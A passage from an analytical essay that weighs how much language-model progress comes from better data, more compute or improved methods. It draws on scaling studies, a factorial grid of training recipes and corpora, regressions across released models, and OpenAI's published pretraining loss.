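At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 million tokens would call for a model of 5 million parameters, so the winning ensemble was 3,600 times that size. Nobody could scale up this far with the text supply of a leading laboratory. At the same ratio, 10 trillion tokens would call for a model of 500 billion parameters, which would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Training a model 3,600 times larger for a single pass would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Substituting compute for text on this scale is practical only where text is scarce, as with a small language or a specialised subject.

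Some researchers have looked for a model that learns more from repeated text. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next token. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change from one epoch to the next, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that autoregressive models performed better at the Chinchilla budget but that diffusion models overtook them after enough epochs. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with up to 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. Adding noise to the autoregressive models' inputs or parameters improved them but did not close the gap.

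Much of the diffusion models' advantage seems to come from weak regularisation in the autoregressive models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and found that autoregressive models did as well or better with similar random disturbances and weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the autoregressive model's 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two are best regarded as about equal. It is less clear whether this also holds for the larger training sets that Ni and colleagues used.

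Random masking slightly improved an autoregressive model that was already well regularised. Xu and colleagues trained the model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses, with a weight on the second. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

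The same experiments contradicted the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and tokens and so predicts that more text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Xu and colleagues found that more text helped larger models more. Compute and data therefore interact even when the new text is of the same kind as the old, and a developer who measures the value of extra text on a small model will underestimate it for a large one.

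### Whether lower loss meant better scores

In most of these experiments, scores on other tasks improved along with the loss, though less regularly. Muennighoff and colleagues tested models of 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks and found no significant difference between training for four epochs on the same text and training for one epoch on new text. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions only after choosing their recipes by loss, which makes accidental tuning to the tests unlikely. Their best ensemble beat the best model from the standard recipe by about 9% on average.

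Xu and colleagues' masked training improved six of eight measures at 1.4 billion parameters. It added 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 2.2 on SciQ, a science test. The models Lovelace and colleagues recommended had the best perplexity and the best results on 19 tasks. But in two of their three comparisons, the older repetition formula's models had better perplexity than the Chinchilla formula's and did slightly worse on the tasks. A small difference in loss is therefore a poor guide to which model is more capable.

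Performance also remains low in absolute terms. Ni and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same 1 billion tokens many times over, and it scored just over 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Chinchilla scored 67.6% with 70 times as many parameters and 1,400 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues' most practical test started from a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and gave it further training on mathematical web text. They used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion and averaged the scores on three mathematics tests:

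| Further training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| The same, in smaller batches | 34.5 |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8 |
| The same, as an ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of compute, because the 73-billion-token run did not use the better settings. Of the 10 points between the original settings on 4 billion tokens and the ensemble, about 4 came from smaller batches, which is a change of method, and 6 from repeated passes and the ensemble, which used more compute. Still, with enough extra computation, a model trained on about a twentieth of the collection could match one trained on all of it. The 69 billion tokens left out were mathematical web pages like those it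 was trained on, so the test shows that compute can make up for a shortage of text on a subject already in the training data, but not that it can make up for a missing subject.

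## Training old and new methods on old and new data

An experimenter can separate the effects of data and method by holding compute fixed and training a model with each combination of old and new. Two methods and two corpora (collections of training text) require four models. This factorial experiment measures each change twice, for example the effect of the new corpus under both the old method and the new one. If the two effects differ, data and method interact.

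In the essay that set out the data view, Beren Millidge proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data. Millidge suggested the Pile, a public corpus, as the old data and Qwen3's training set as the new, and would have bet "very substantially" that the datasets would matter more than the recipes. Alibaba has not released Qwen3's training set, so outsiders have to use public corpora instead.

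### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026 Patel and Han published a larger version of the experiment, with one open recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They differ in architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and parameter initialisation. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest is Ultra-FineWeb, whose English part holds about a trillion tokens that a classifier selected from a larger web collection.

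Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how scores rise with compute, they also trained models at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, repeating each set-up with at least three random seeds (different random starts). They searched for a good learning rate, so a recipe was less likely to do worse just because its training steps were the wrong size.

They scored the models with OLMES (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard for ten sets of multiple-choice questions on school science, common sense and general knowledge. Small models do poorly with lettered options, so the standard allows the test program to show them only the question and compare the probabilities they give to the text of each answer. Guessing would score about 33% on average, because most sets offer four or five options but three offer only two.

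The resulting compute multipliers at 10¹⁹ FLOP were 12.0 for data and 3.7 for method. Because the two gains multiply together, it makes more sense to compare the logarithms of the multipliers. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and method 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total. Patel and Han instead report 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. The logarithmic comparison still supports the title of their article, but less strongly.

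### Why the two multipliers don't multiply

Patel and Han also conclude that the gains from data and method are mostly independent, because a simple model in which each corpus and each recipe adds a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in the grid's scores. But the data and method multipliers don't behave independently. Their product is 44, far above the joint gain of about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year over six years).

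One reason is that R² can be high even when the interaction is large. In the invented example used earlier to divide a gain between compute and data (scores of 40, 50, 55 and 75), 10 of the 35 points came from the interaction, yet an additive model explains 96% of the variance in the four scores. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once, so the 12% of variance their model leaves unexplained could be interaction, noise or both.

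The other reason is that the grid compares scores at a single budget, whereas a multiplier compares budgets at a single score. Suppose the old set-up scores 30 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and gains 4 points with every tenfold increase in compute, as do the set-ups with only one change. The set-up with both changes gains 6.8. With suitable starting points, the scores at the grid's budget are:

| | Old method | New method |
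|---|---|---|
| Old data | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| New data | 32.3 | 34.6 |

These gains add up exactly (2.3 + 4.3 = 6.6). But the compute needed to reach a score of 30 falls 3.7-fold with the new method, 12-fold with the new data and only 15-fold with both, because the combined set-up's score drops faster as the budget shrinks. These curves are made up, and the real discrepancy may be partly due to noise or to the extrapolation that two of the set-ups needed. But the curves show that additive score gains are little guide to how compute multipliers combine.

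The joint gain is 15-fold, and data's share of it depends on whether data or method is counted first. If data is counted first, it contributes a factor of 12, or 92% of the gain on a log scale. If method is counted first, data adds a further factor of about 4, or 52%. The Shapley average of the two shares is 72%. At this scale and on this test, data therefore contributes more than method in either order, but the margin ranges from very small to very large.

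### What kind of data gain the grid measured

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains more text than that, so the hundredfold growth in corpus size since 2019 made little difference in these experiments. The multiplier of 12 must therefore come mainly from which pages the corpora contain and how cleanly their makers extracted the text. A large training run would also benefit from the extra text, but the grid hardly measures that benefit.

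Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, selected text partly by its effect on benchmarks. They trained a nearly finished model of 1 billion parameters on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of which were candidate text. They used the candidates that improved the results as examples of good text to train their classifier. The examples included textbooks, synthetic educational text and collections of instructions with answers. This is a sensible way to build a corpus, but some of the gain may come from text that resembles multiple-choice benchmarks, in which case the multiplier would be lower on other kinds of work.

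The ranking of corpora can also change with the length of training. Wang and colleagues compared FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, with FineWeb-Edu, its more educational subset. After 8 billion tokens of training, FineWeb-Edu scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. After 380 billion, FineWeb scored higher on HellaSwag and two other common-sense tests. All three tests are in OLMES. Patel and Han's runs were closer in length to the 8-billion-token comparison.

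### Whether the data gain survives at larger scale

Patel and Han's doubts about strict filtering for large models apply especially to frontier models. Developers train these on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, up to 100 times as many, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A model with 10 billion parameters trained at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio would need 20 trillion tokens, or 20 passes over the English part of Ultra-FineWeb. Its developer might do better with more text of lower average quality.

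In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for many epochs and measured the loss on three other text collections. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the raw sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. But from 330 million parameters upwards, with enough training, models did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, presumably because such documents still show which words occur together.

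Raw text beat filtered text only when compute was plentiful relative to text, and the largest developers haven't reached that point. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would start to beat a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 10,000 times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Very strict filters fail at much lower compute. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the top-quality tier of a corpus got worse on two benchmarks beyond roughly 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had used up that tier and begun to overfit. Developers should therefore filter less strictly as compute grows, but there is no evidence here that today's frontier models have stopped benefiting from filtering.

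There is also some evidence of a large data multiplier at compute levels above Patel and Han's range. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which the training efficiency of most older corpora differed by no more than a factor of three. The makers of DCLM-Baseline, a newer corpus, report a tenfold gain. If that figure is right, a gain close to Patel and Han's persists at up to a thousand times their compute.

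The grid may also understate the benefit of new methods. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of these methods was to make very large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and the chips can spend too long waiting for data. A method that solves such problems helps little at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where they hardly arise, so only a grid at frontier scale would show its benefit.

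### Measuring method alone

Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the method. They ran ablations, in which researchers remove or reverse one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs, on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the model before each layer instead of after it. A newer optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of representing word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the formula applied inside each layer) 1.17-fold. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. When they reversed four such components at once to approximate an early Transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the approximation.

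On a log scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they extrapolate for 2023 budgets comes instead from two changes that matter more at larger scale. Switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer contributes 352-fold, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and tokens contributes another 3.7-fold. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's newsletter that the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP.

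The total does not contradict Patel and Han's 3.7 for method. The largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list is the move to the Transformer, and Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

The paper's results also don't yield an estimate of how much data contributed. An earlier statistical study of published models estimated algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. In the first version of the paper the gap was about 3, and some readers took it to measure the contribution of data. A co-author replied under a post about Millidge's essay that the paper makes no such claim, and the person who wrote the post withdrew that interpretation. The gap could also come from better tokenisers, many small innovations, or an error in the extrapolation. More importantly, both totals are based on loss, which may barely change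 when better data improves a model.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest under way since 2024, gives a much higher estimate of the gain from better methods. Entrants must train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of GPT-2 Small, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. They can't change the corpus, so the records reflect improvements in method. Nearly all the time saved has come from using fewer operations, with faster software contributing only about 1.1-fold. The records imply a gain since GPT-2 of about 1.6-fold a year, or almost thirtyfold from 2019 to 2026, whereas Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain is equivalent to 1.24-fold a year.

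Over-specialisation probably explains part of the difference. Entrants tune everything to one model size and one target loss, and some of their tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Patel and Han's recipes came from developers who wanted a good general-purpose model, and may lack improvements found since in the contest. The contest also measures loss, while the grid measures benchmark scores.

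### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

By 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, could train a model called nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Karpathy puts the cost of the original in 2019 at about $43,000, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the fall might break down:

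| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Apart from hardware, the factors multiply to 100, and data accounts for 45% of that on a log scale. This split is a guess by someone who says they have no experience of training language models, and only the total and the hardware factor are based on price data. If method had improved thirtyfold, as the speedrun implies, data and optimisations together would account for only about a 3.3-fold gain. The figure for optimisations has some outside support. The first version of the post allowed up to 20-fold for them, but a commenter estimated about twofold, because large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and have mostly used around 40% to 55% since.

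Karpathy's earlier replications of GPT-2 give a more direct but still rough estimate of the gain from better data. The replica of GPT-2 Small matched the original's HellaSwag score with under 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the replica of the largest GPT-2 did so with under 30 billion. OpenAI probably trained each model on about 100 billion. The saving is therefore about tenfold for the small model and three- to fourfold for the large one, which fits the idea that better data helps small models most. But OpenAI seems to have reached 100 billion tokens by making about ten passes over the same text, and it trained the small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Some of the saving therefore comes from using data more efficiently, and the gain from data quality alone may be only two- to fourfold.

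### Loss and benchmark scores credit data differently

Studies that measure loss find large gains from method, while the studies in which data matters most measure benchmark scores. This difference is partly deliberate. Patel and Han could not sensibly rank corpora by loss on one fixed text, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on. Held-out pages from OpenWebText, for example, would favour the model trained on OpenWebText. A benchmark avoids that bias but favours a corpus rich in text like its questions.

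In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), with the loss on ordinary text on one axis and the loss on correct benchmark answers on the other. Models trained on the same corpus fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size or optimiser. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, barely moved the curve, but changing the corpus moved it a lot.

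A better method therefore moves a model further along an existing curve, so both its loss on ordinary text and its answers improve. A better corpus can move the model to a different curve, where it gives better answers at the same loss. A study that measures only loss on ordinary text would miss that improvement.

Stricter filtering can raise a model's benchmark scores while also raising its loss on good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined the common practice of training a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, then keeping the web pages it scores highest. They trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, always with enough text to avoid repetition. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that is also part of OLMES, generally rose as the selection became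 stricter. But with most choices of good documents, the loss on those documents fell and then rose. With two of these choices, the model trained on the strictest selection predicted the good documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. It ranks a page x by the ratio

p(x | good set) / p(x | ordinary web)

so a page scores highly if it resembles the good set and also differs from most of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one of the good sets into tenths by this score. As the selection became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the part closest to the ARC-Easy questions. The filter thus improved prediction of the text that matters for the test at the expense of the rest. When they used ARC-Easy itself as the good set, loss and score improved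 together, and the score was the highest of all.

Loss predicts benchmark scores more reliably when the kind of training text stays the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data at different model sizes, and all the benchmark results fell on a single curve against loss. Even then, loss is too coarse to decide between similar methods. In *ArchSpace* (2026), models of about a billion parameters trained on identical data all finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score.

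## What can be inferred from released models and published loss curves

Only the developers of frontier models could run such a grid of training runs at full scale, and none has published one. Outsiders have to try to infer the results from public benchmark scores, rough figures for training compute and, since November 2026, records of pretraining loss from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

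The usual method is a regression, which finds the version of a chosen formula that best fits the data. In its simplest form,

S = a + b·log₁₀C + g·t

where S is a model's score, C its training compute and t its release date in years. The constant b is the gain from ten times as much compute, and g is the yearly gain at constant compute. If next year's models can match this year's with m times less compute, then b·log₁₀m = g, so

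m = 10^(g/b)

For example, with 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 5 points for each year, m is about 6.8.

The quantity g includes every change over the years that C, the training compute, leaves out, although researchers often call m the rate of algorithmic progress. Better text, new RL tasks and better optimisers all raise g. So does unreported compute, such as that used for rollouts, teacher models and longer reasoning during evaluation. The amount of text is already part of C, because C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Gains from training on twice as many tokens therefore count as compute gains, while gains from replacing poor text with good text count as algorithmic progress.

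Frontier models alone can't even separate b from g, because their compute has risen steadily with time. Suppose that frontier compute grows tenfold every two years and scores rise by 8 points a year. Then b/2 + g = 8, and all these combinations fit equally well:

| Points per tenfold compute (b) | Points per year (g) | Yearly multiplier (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |

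Choosing among them requires models released at about the same time but trained with very different amounts of compute, so the answer depends heavily on small models. Developers often distil small models from larger ones, and the formula does not count the larger models' compute.

### Estimates from hundreds of models

Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, so a long comparison needs a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

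score = σ(α·(K − H))

where K is the model's capability, H the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, yet the capability of the best models rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By comparing capability with training compute, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

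A single capability score hides the uneven progress that targeted data would produce, but some of that unevenness is visible in the gaps between models' predicted and actual benchmark scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different skills.

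Some estimates are much higher. The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher put the yearly gain at up to 60-fold for matching a capability level that another model has already reached. One objection is that a few inefficient models account for this result. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, any competent successor will make progress look very fast.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen can depend heavily on which models are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tracks the least compute with which any model had reached 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If the fall took the 26 months from January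 2023 to the end of the sample, the yearly rates are about sixfold and sixtyfold.

Their main analysis covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

log-odds of score = constant + b·log C + period + developer + remainder

where "period" stands for one of three release periods and "developer" captures how much better a company's models do than their compute and date predict. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Progress shared by all developers between the first period and the last was worth 7.5 times as much compute.

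The developer effects are large too. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times. Microsoft's figure is ambiguous evidence for the data view. Its small Phi models learned largely from synthetic, textbook-style text, but larger models generated much of that text, and 6ND doesn't include their compute. The figure may therefore partly reflect compute that someone else used.

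Mertens and colleagues used the Shapley method to divide the variation in scores among these causes. Compute explained 32% of it across all models and 45% among major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and the period only 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% comes from something about individual models that the formula doesn't capture. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Data could well explain much of that gap, but so could fine-tuning or errors in the compute figures.

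One analysis attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period studied, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, compute's estimated share rose from 77% to 88%. Growth in compute alone could account for the whole improvement.

This comparison probably overstates compute's role. GPT-4 came out during the first period and was much stronger than Llama 2, scoring 126 against 114 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. Starting from Llama 2 therefore exaggerates how far the frontier moved. The compute figures are also uncertain. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues report growth of nearly 5,000-fold, so they must have put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although OpenAI has never published its size. If the true figure were ten times lower,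 compute's contribution to the gain would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 in log-odds. That would still be the largest single contribution, but would leave more than three-quarters of a unit for other causes to explain.

When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard competition mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and shared progress grew from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The wider gap fits a data-driven explanation better than a general improvement in method, because a better optimiser should help in most subjects. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an efficiency factor also looks larger on any test where extra compute raises scores more slowly.

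Another way to look for targeted improvement is to check whether the best score attainable with a given amount of compute has changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses pretraining compute to predict the 98th percentile of scores among released models, instead of the average. The fitting rule penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so only 2% of models score above the fitted curve. If a curve fitted to older models is still valid, about 2% of newer models should score above it.

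In an independent reproduction of that analysis, the boundary held on four tests and moved on two: hard mathematics problems and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The share of newer models above the old boundary works out to about 4.5% on those two tests, compared with about 0.6% on the other four. Developers have invested heavily in training data for both mathematics and instruction-following, so one would expect targeted data to produce this pattern. Unreported compute could also produce it, because pretraining compute figures exclude reinforcement learning, which developers have used most on problems whose answers a program can check. A separate test for contamination on a 2025 mathematics competition was inconclusive (p = 0.15).

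### When each developer sped up

A sudden change in the speed of progress can act as a natural experiment if it coincides with something the developer changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can usually complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

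In November 2026, nostalgebraist separated the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models account for the 2024 speed-up, when their slope roughly doubled. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, whereas two new causes that each accelerated the whole industry should have left the frontier moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist argues that the simplest explanation is that both companies expanded reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

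The two companies' trends steepened at different dates, which rules out some alternatives. An advance that every laboratory could adopt at once, such as a published method or a better chip, should have affected both companies at about the same time. The index's scale is also an unlikely cause. If the scale were stretched above a certain score, each company's trend should have steepened as its models passed that score. OpenAI's trend steepened when its models were at about 128, while Anthropic's steepened only after its models had reached the high 140s.

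However, the explanation relies on dates that nobody has observed independently. Neither company has published how much it spent on reinforcement learning month by month, so the bend in each trend is also the main evidence for when the expansion happened. Two companies are a very small sample. Epoch AI's scores also complicate the picture, because they look as much like a jump as a change of slope:

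| OpenAI model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |

OpenAI's best score rose by 14 points in the seven months up to o1, its first full reasoning model, and by 10 in the following year. This difference is not visible in a straight line fitted to the later points. Anthropic's best score had a smaller jump of 7.5 points between October 2024 and February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with visible reasoning. If that jump reflects Anthropic's introduction of reasoning, the acceleration of late 2025 must have come from a much larger expansion of reinforcement learning or from something else.

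METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

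The public part of that evidence is open to interpretation too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different selections of models. One version fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model would be at least partly compute-driven. Even if AI researchers caused the acceleration, they could have done it by improving the data, the method or the use of compute.

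Knowing when a developer expanded reinforcement learning would not show whether compute or data caused a gain, because the expansion gives the model more tasks, more compute and a revised training method at once. Epoch AI also notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at the time of answering all arrived within the same few months. A change in the slope of the performance trend therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes.

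Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, WeirdML V2. This test gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. That would fit a gain concentrated in the skills that training emphasized, although a single test can also miss an acceleration because its scores are noisy.

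### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids most of these complications because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that later techniques mainly put it to use. If so, progress in prediction would be the best guide to overall progress.

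OpenAI measured the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a ratio between four and ten.

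The ratio is so high partly because there was hardly any progress in the years just before. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first line drops in total. It then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year, more slowly than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

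In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) bases a rival explanation on that long pause. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied a backlog of improvements, and then used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large run. This catch-up would not require help from AI systems doing research, and the fast decline would end once the backlog was used up. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

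A graph of loss against date doesn't separate the effects of compute, data and method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead. If the new models lay further right on the old models' curve, compute would explain their lower loss. If they lay below that curve, data or method must have improved.

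Without that axis, it is hard even to estimate how much compute the improvement is equivalent to. Under the scaling law L − E = A·C^(−α), with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 6 times as much compute if the floor E were zero, and about 100 times as much if it were 0.5. The right exponent for OpenAI's models may be quite different, and the floor for its code is just as uncertain.

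### Whether the held-out text favours newer models

A change in measurement could also have affected the curve's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well overall would have an 11% higher average loss per token. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Such an error could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

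Ord objects more specifically that the held-out text is all code, and that recent models train more on code. Holding text out of training prevents a model from memorising it, but not from learning from similar text. If OpenAI trained newer models on other parts of its codebase, or on more code that uses the same libraries and conventions, the loss would fall without any broader gain in ability.

The effect could be large, because a few hard tokens account for much of the average loss. Suppose that 5% of the tokens are names specific to the project, and that a model used to give each correct name a probability of 2%. If similar code in the new training data raises this to 40%, the loss on those tokens falls by 3.0, and the average loss falls by 0.15 even if the model predicts every other token as before. That is nearly all of the decline METR measured for a full year.

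Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this explanation. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He used nine collections of text, including web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended. The three mixtures gave strongly correlated results, so among these models, those that predicted code well also predicted other text well. Ivanov's conclusions hardly depended on which mixture he used.

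This makes a pure coding artefact at OpenAI less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov used new text from many places, while OpenAI used text only from its own codebase, which it is better placed than anyone to imitate in training. A strong correlation across models that differ a hundredfold in size is also compatible with a sizeable change in one company's mixture of text. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same curve for text it had no reason to target. If the February 2026 break appeared there too, similarity to the held-out code couldn't be the main cause.

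### Equal loss, unequal scores

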